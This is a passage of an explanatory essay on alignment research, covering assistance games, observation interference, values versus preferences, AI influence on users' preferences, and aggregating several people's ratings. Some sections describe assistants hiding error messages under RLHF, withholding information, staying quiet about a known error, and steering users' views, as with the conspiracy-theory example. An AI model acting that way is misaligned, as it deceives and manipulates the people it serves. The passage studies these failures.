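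If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Waiting may still be better if the person's next few moves are likely to show whether it does. The assistant can't ask questions in this game, so it has to learn from the person's actions and corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

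All of this requires a model of the person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several such models with real players, who finished 42% of a house in five minutes and 95% in twenty:

| Model of the person | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 17% | 71% |
| Combines imitation with planning | 44% | 91% |

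The approximately Boltzmann-rational model built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. Training with it produced some of the worst assistants, while training with the combined model produced the best. The combined model's imitation component learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five players, which is encouraging for such a narrow task. A model of how people ask for help with their work or their health would need to cover much more.

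With the combined model as its partner, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper reduced it only to 241. In a study with 16 people, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed compared with building alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The study did not include a comparison with RLHF, because raters would find it hard to judge a single step or block by itself. It shows that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before, but not that they would produce better assistants than RLHF.

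### Whether a shared goal prevents deception

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception. An assistant trained with RLHF gets a higher reward if it fools its raters, but in an assistance game the reward depends on the person's true goal, so giving a false impression of success doesn't increase it.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which assistance games have an advantage over learning from ratings. An assistant installs software, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, the user should not run the experiment, and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.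 The best assistant therefore turns on the log, which reveals its own failures. Earlier work found that RLHF, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

However, the argument holds only if the machine considers an adequate range of possible goals and has an adequate model of the human. Suppose an assistant finds a wrong figure in a report it has already delivered. If the only goals it considers possible concern how soon the user can finish work, keeping quiet is best under all of them, even if the user would want to know. The assistant would then mislead the user, although doing so would not earn it a higher rating. If it also assumes that users check every figure before they approve a report, it will treat approval as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

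Training also requires a way to score the assistant against the true goal. In Minecraft, the program compares the building with the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that another language model, given the user's goal, should judge the result. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still have to satisfy the judge. But a judge without access to the contract would reward an invented notice period, just as the raters did.

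Even an assistant that fully shares the user's goal may have reasons to restrict or alter what the user sees. Emmons and colleagues identify three such reasons. The first is that the assistant may know something it can't tell the user. If only the assistant knows which versions of a program will work on the user's computer, it can help by hiding the ones that won't. This reason disappears if the assistant can tell the user which versions work without any effort from either of them.

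Second, the assistant may want to learn the user's preferences. In one example, it makes two similar computers look different to find out which type the user prefers. It doesn't need to do this if it and the user can communicate freely.

The third reason comes from the model of the human. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so a user who reads only the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 1, they choose the better setting 98.2% of the time after reading the summary and get 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they choose it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and get 3.86 on average. Under this model, the assistant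 should therefore withhold the manual. But if real users can follow the manual without making more mistakes, withholding it doesn't help them and keeps them from knowing how much is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Most users won't know the policy. Someone who sees a shortened list of versions and doesn't know the assistant filtered it will probably conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

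## Whether what is learned is a human value, and whose

In an assistance game, a fixed parameter, theta, represents what one person wants. A machine could infer theta perfectly without learning anything we would normally call a human value. Alignment research seldom discusses the difference between what a person wants and what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) classified 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 53% treated them as static, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

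Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The researchers found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, mostly about learning from human feedback, so many of the papers were bound to rely on preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static.

### What a set of weights can miss

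Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a diet and, a few weeks later, asks it to order a cake.

The diet may only be a task goal, such as losing five kilos by June. The value behind it might be staying fit enough to play with her children. A machine that learned only the goal might suggest skipping meals, and after June it would have no basis for further advice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a machine could identify a task goal, such as a recipe or the shape of a tower.

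The request for cake reveals a preference, but she may not endorse it on reflection. She might regret the cake the next morning, or she might have decided that the diet was making her miserable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder version. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

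The assistant may also have changed her mind. If it has been telling her for two weeks that one treat does no harm, her wish for cake may have come from those conversations.

Even a perfect model of one person's values does not settle what a household assistant should order when the people in the household disagree. For example, a woman may want no sugar in the house while her husband and son want a birthday cake.

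### The case against preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They divide the usual approach into four claims and dispute each one:

1. **People act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, which a reward or utility function can represent.** Tan and colleagues reply that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, such as health or honesty, and a ranking of options omits those reasons. A reward function that scores only the current situation also can't express the wish to keep a promise, unless its description of the situation includes the promise.
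2. **A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.** They reply that a rational agent need not be able to rank every pair of options. Expected utility theory also doesn't tell anyone which preferences are worth having.
3. **Aligning a machine with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.** They reply that preferences change, vary with context and depend on other people, so there may be no single set to satisfy. Some preferences are also unacceptable, such as a wish to hurt someone.
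4. **Aligning a machine with several people means satisfying their combined preferences.** They reply that there is no agreed scale for comparing one person's preferences with another's. The judgements that developers collect may not even concern what is good for the people who make them.

The reply to the second claim addresses a standard argument that people who can't rank two options can be exploited. Suppose someone can't rank a job in research against a job in teaching. They swap the research job for the teaching job, then swap that for the same research job at a lower salary, and end up worse off than they began. Tan and colleagues point to a rule that prevents this, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. The person would then refuse the lower-paid research job without having to decide whether research is better than teaching.

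Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence about people's values and should not themselves be the target.

### Standards for a role

Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It considers the values behind a request as well as the request itself. It lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to harm others.

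Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it. A written constitution makes such a standard explicit.

In Alice's case, a good assistant would presumably remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she has reconsidered. But the ideal doesn't determine how many reminders are too many, or what the assistant should do if she simply repeats the order.

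Much of the case against preferences applies only to crude models of them, and a defender can answer it with better models. A utility function over whole histories can represent promises. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests is a preference, and so is a wish for an assistant that follows certain norms. Tan and colleagues respond that such flexible functions are very hard to infer, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

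Perhaps the best defence of preferences is that they leave the user in charge. Alice can correct a machine that gets her preferences wrong, but if its developers have decided that her health outweighs her requests, she can't overrule them by changing her mind. Negotiated standards would reduce this danger only if users had a real say in the negotiation.

Tan and colleagues also accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. An assistant that follows their ideal still has to learn each user's preferences. The dispute therefore matters most for assistants that help someone for months, across many parts of life.

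### Asking people about their values

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values directly, through conversation:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what should matter in the answer. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot may ask what good thing it protects, or when they or someone they admire acted on it.
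3. The chatbot writes a "values card", which lists what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice. The participant can edit it.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a character moves from one card's value to another's. Participants vote on whether the character became wiser.
5. If most voters agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a "moral graph". The PageRank algorithm, which Google developed for web pages, then ranks a value highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values.

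A trial with 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, produced a graph of 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had a fair position in the graph. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had faced that decision rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that the method can give weight to experience without anyone selecting experts beforehand, but it is only one example.

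The votes are harder to interpret than the satisfaction scores because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. A useful check would be to tell the stories in the opposite direction and see whether the votes reverse.

Participants judged cards written for their own question suitable 38.2% of the time, and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that many cards are too general to suit a question about abortion better than one about homework. The trial covered only Americans and ended once the graph was built, so it doesn't show how a model trained on these values would behave.

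Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already had or helped create new ones.

### When the machine changes the person

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of a decision problem so that the person's preferences, written as theta, can change. The probability of each new state and each new set of preferences depends on the current state, the current preferences and the machine's action. They define a machine as influencing someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing.

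In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first round and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later round +100. Three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A machine that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him, although he would originally have objected.

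The obvious repair is to use Bob's original preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned them, it will work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Preferences the machine serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Permits any influence they come to approve of |
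| Those they had at the start | Can stop them from changing their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the machine | Rules out helping them to develop better ones |
| Those they have at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the machine little to do |
| Those they have now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait and limits what the machine can do |
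| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Every set they might come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

A conversation with a chatbot can shift the values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. On a standard values questionnaire, those who had a conversation gave more priority to personal interests relative to social ones than those who read the text, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A machine that inferred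 a user's values from such a conversation might therefore record a temporary shift that it had helped to cause.

Repeated use may have longer-lasting effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on people who used AI every day for a month. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the share who would rather take such matters to an AI than to a person rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned other topics, it hardly changed (20.2% to 19.0%). Some people may have learned that the AI was useful, which is a reasonable basis for preferring it. Even so, a developer who surveyed users only at the end of the month would find demand that the product had partly created.

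People's opinion of a conversation is a poor guide to whether it influenced them. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the models did not predict whose priorities had shifted. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a spoken debate about feminism with 616 participants, the model's sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion.

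### What a test would have to measure

A test that measures only the final gap between a user's values and an assistant's estimate of them can't show which of the two changed. Suppose a user gives health a weight of 0.8 in choosing food, and the assistant estimates it at 0.5. If both figures are 0.5 a month later, the gap has closed because the user's weight changed, and the assistant has learned nothing. If both are 0.8, the gap has closed because the assistant learned the user's original weight.

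A better test would measure:

- the person's values before the conversation, using questions that the machine did not write
- the machine's estimate of those values before and after
- the person's values immediately afterwards and again some weeks later
- the same changes in similar people who did not talk to the machine
- whether the machine can predict what the person would endorse in situations unlike the original task
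- whether the person, on learning how their values changed and what the machine did, approves of the change

If users' weight on health falls by 0.3 on average, and by 0.1 in the comparison group, the machine lowered it by 0.2 on average. Rahman and colleagues took most of the measurements of people but didn't measure what the models inferred about them. The scout study measured the machine's estimates, but the researchers had assigned the values being estimated. Even the last item in the list isn't conclusive, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion.

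Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as an outside standard for judging how language models influence opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. For the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models, and most discussed policies that earlier polls had covered. Their average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, which did not happen among participants who chatted about travel. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed in the polls, did not narrow after the chats. The study covers opinions on policy rather than values, and the chats and polls could have shifted opinions similarly for different reasons. The standard's advantage is that people can accept it without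 first agreeing on which opinions are right.

### Three people and one objective

Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara rate four ways an assistant could respond when someone on a diet asks for cake:

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and mention the diet | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Order the cake | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ask what has changed | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Send general advice on nutrition | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

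A machine that maximises the average sends the general advice and ranks asking second. None of the three people ranks the advice first, so the machine's objective matches none of their rankings.

Training on comparisons leads to the same result. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with several raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The advice gets two points from each person, or 6 in total. Asking gets 5, and the other two responses get 3.5 each, including half a point each from Cara's tie. A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel, so the advice would still win if Ana had given it 3 instead of 5.

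There is a serious argument for averaging. Suppose that people share the same beliefs about the facts, that they and the machine all maximise expected utility, and that the machine follows any unanimous preference. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the machine's objective must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights or a common scale. If Ana had scored out of 20, doubling all her figures, refusal would win by 22 points to 20.

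The compromise is more reasonable if the three people share one assistant, because general advice at least avoids giving anyone a response they hate. If each person has their own assistant, averaging gives everyone a response they rate 5 when they could all have had one they rate 10.

*PRISM-X* (2026) tests this kind of personalisation with people who had given feedback on language models in an earlier project. Each participant talks to four models: one unpersonalised, one personalised only by its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and one that also has weights for that person's own preferences. They rank the models by preference and separately guess which ones are tailored to their tastes. The design can therefore show whether people benefit from personalisation or merely like a model that seems tailored to them.

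The moral graph also preserves disagreement, by omitting any recommendation between two values when participants can't agree that one is wiser or find a third that reconciles them. This happened about 4% of the time. Tan and colleagues also discuss giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. For example, if most raters don't notice that a joke is antisemitic, Jewish raters' judgements might count for more.

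Current models don't seem to preserve much of the variety in human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 language models' answers to survey questions with those of about 95,000 people. The models' answers clustered close together. Most models were further from the nearest country, judged by its average profile and spread of answers, than the two most different countries were from each other. A single model need not answer like a whole population, since no single person does. But if most available models have similar values, switching models won't help someone whose values are different.

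Tan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on rules than on a ranking of every outcome. Ana, Ben and Cara might agree, for instance, that an assistant should follow whatever instruction its user gave when starting the diet. Ana could tell hers to refuse, Ben could tell his to order the cake, and Cara could tell hers to ask. The rule would not help a family decide whether to have a birthday cake in a shared kitchen, because somebody would have to give way.
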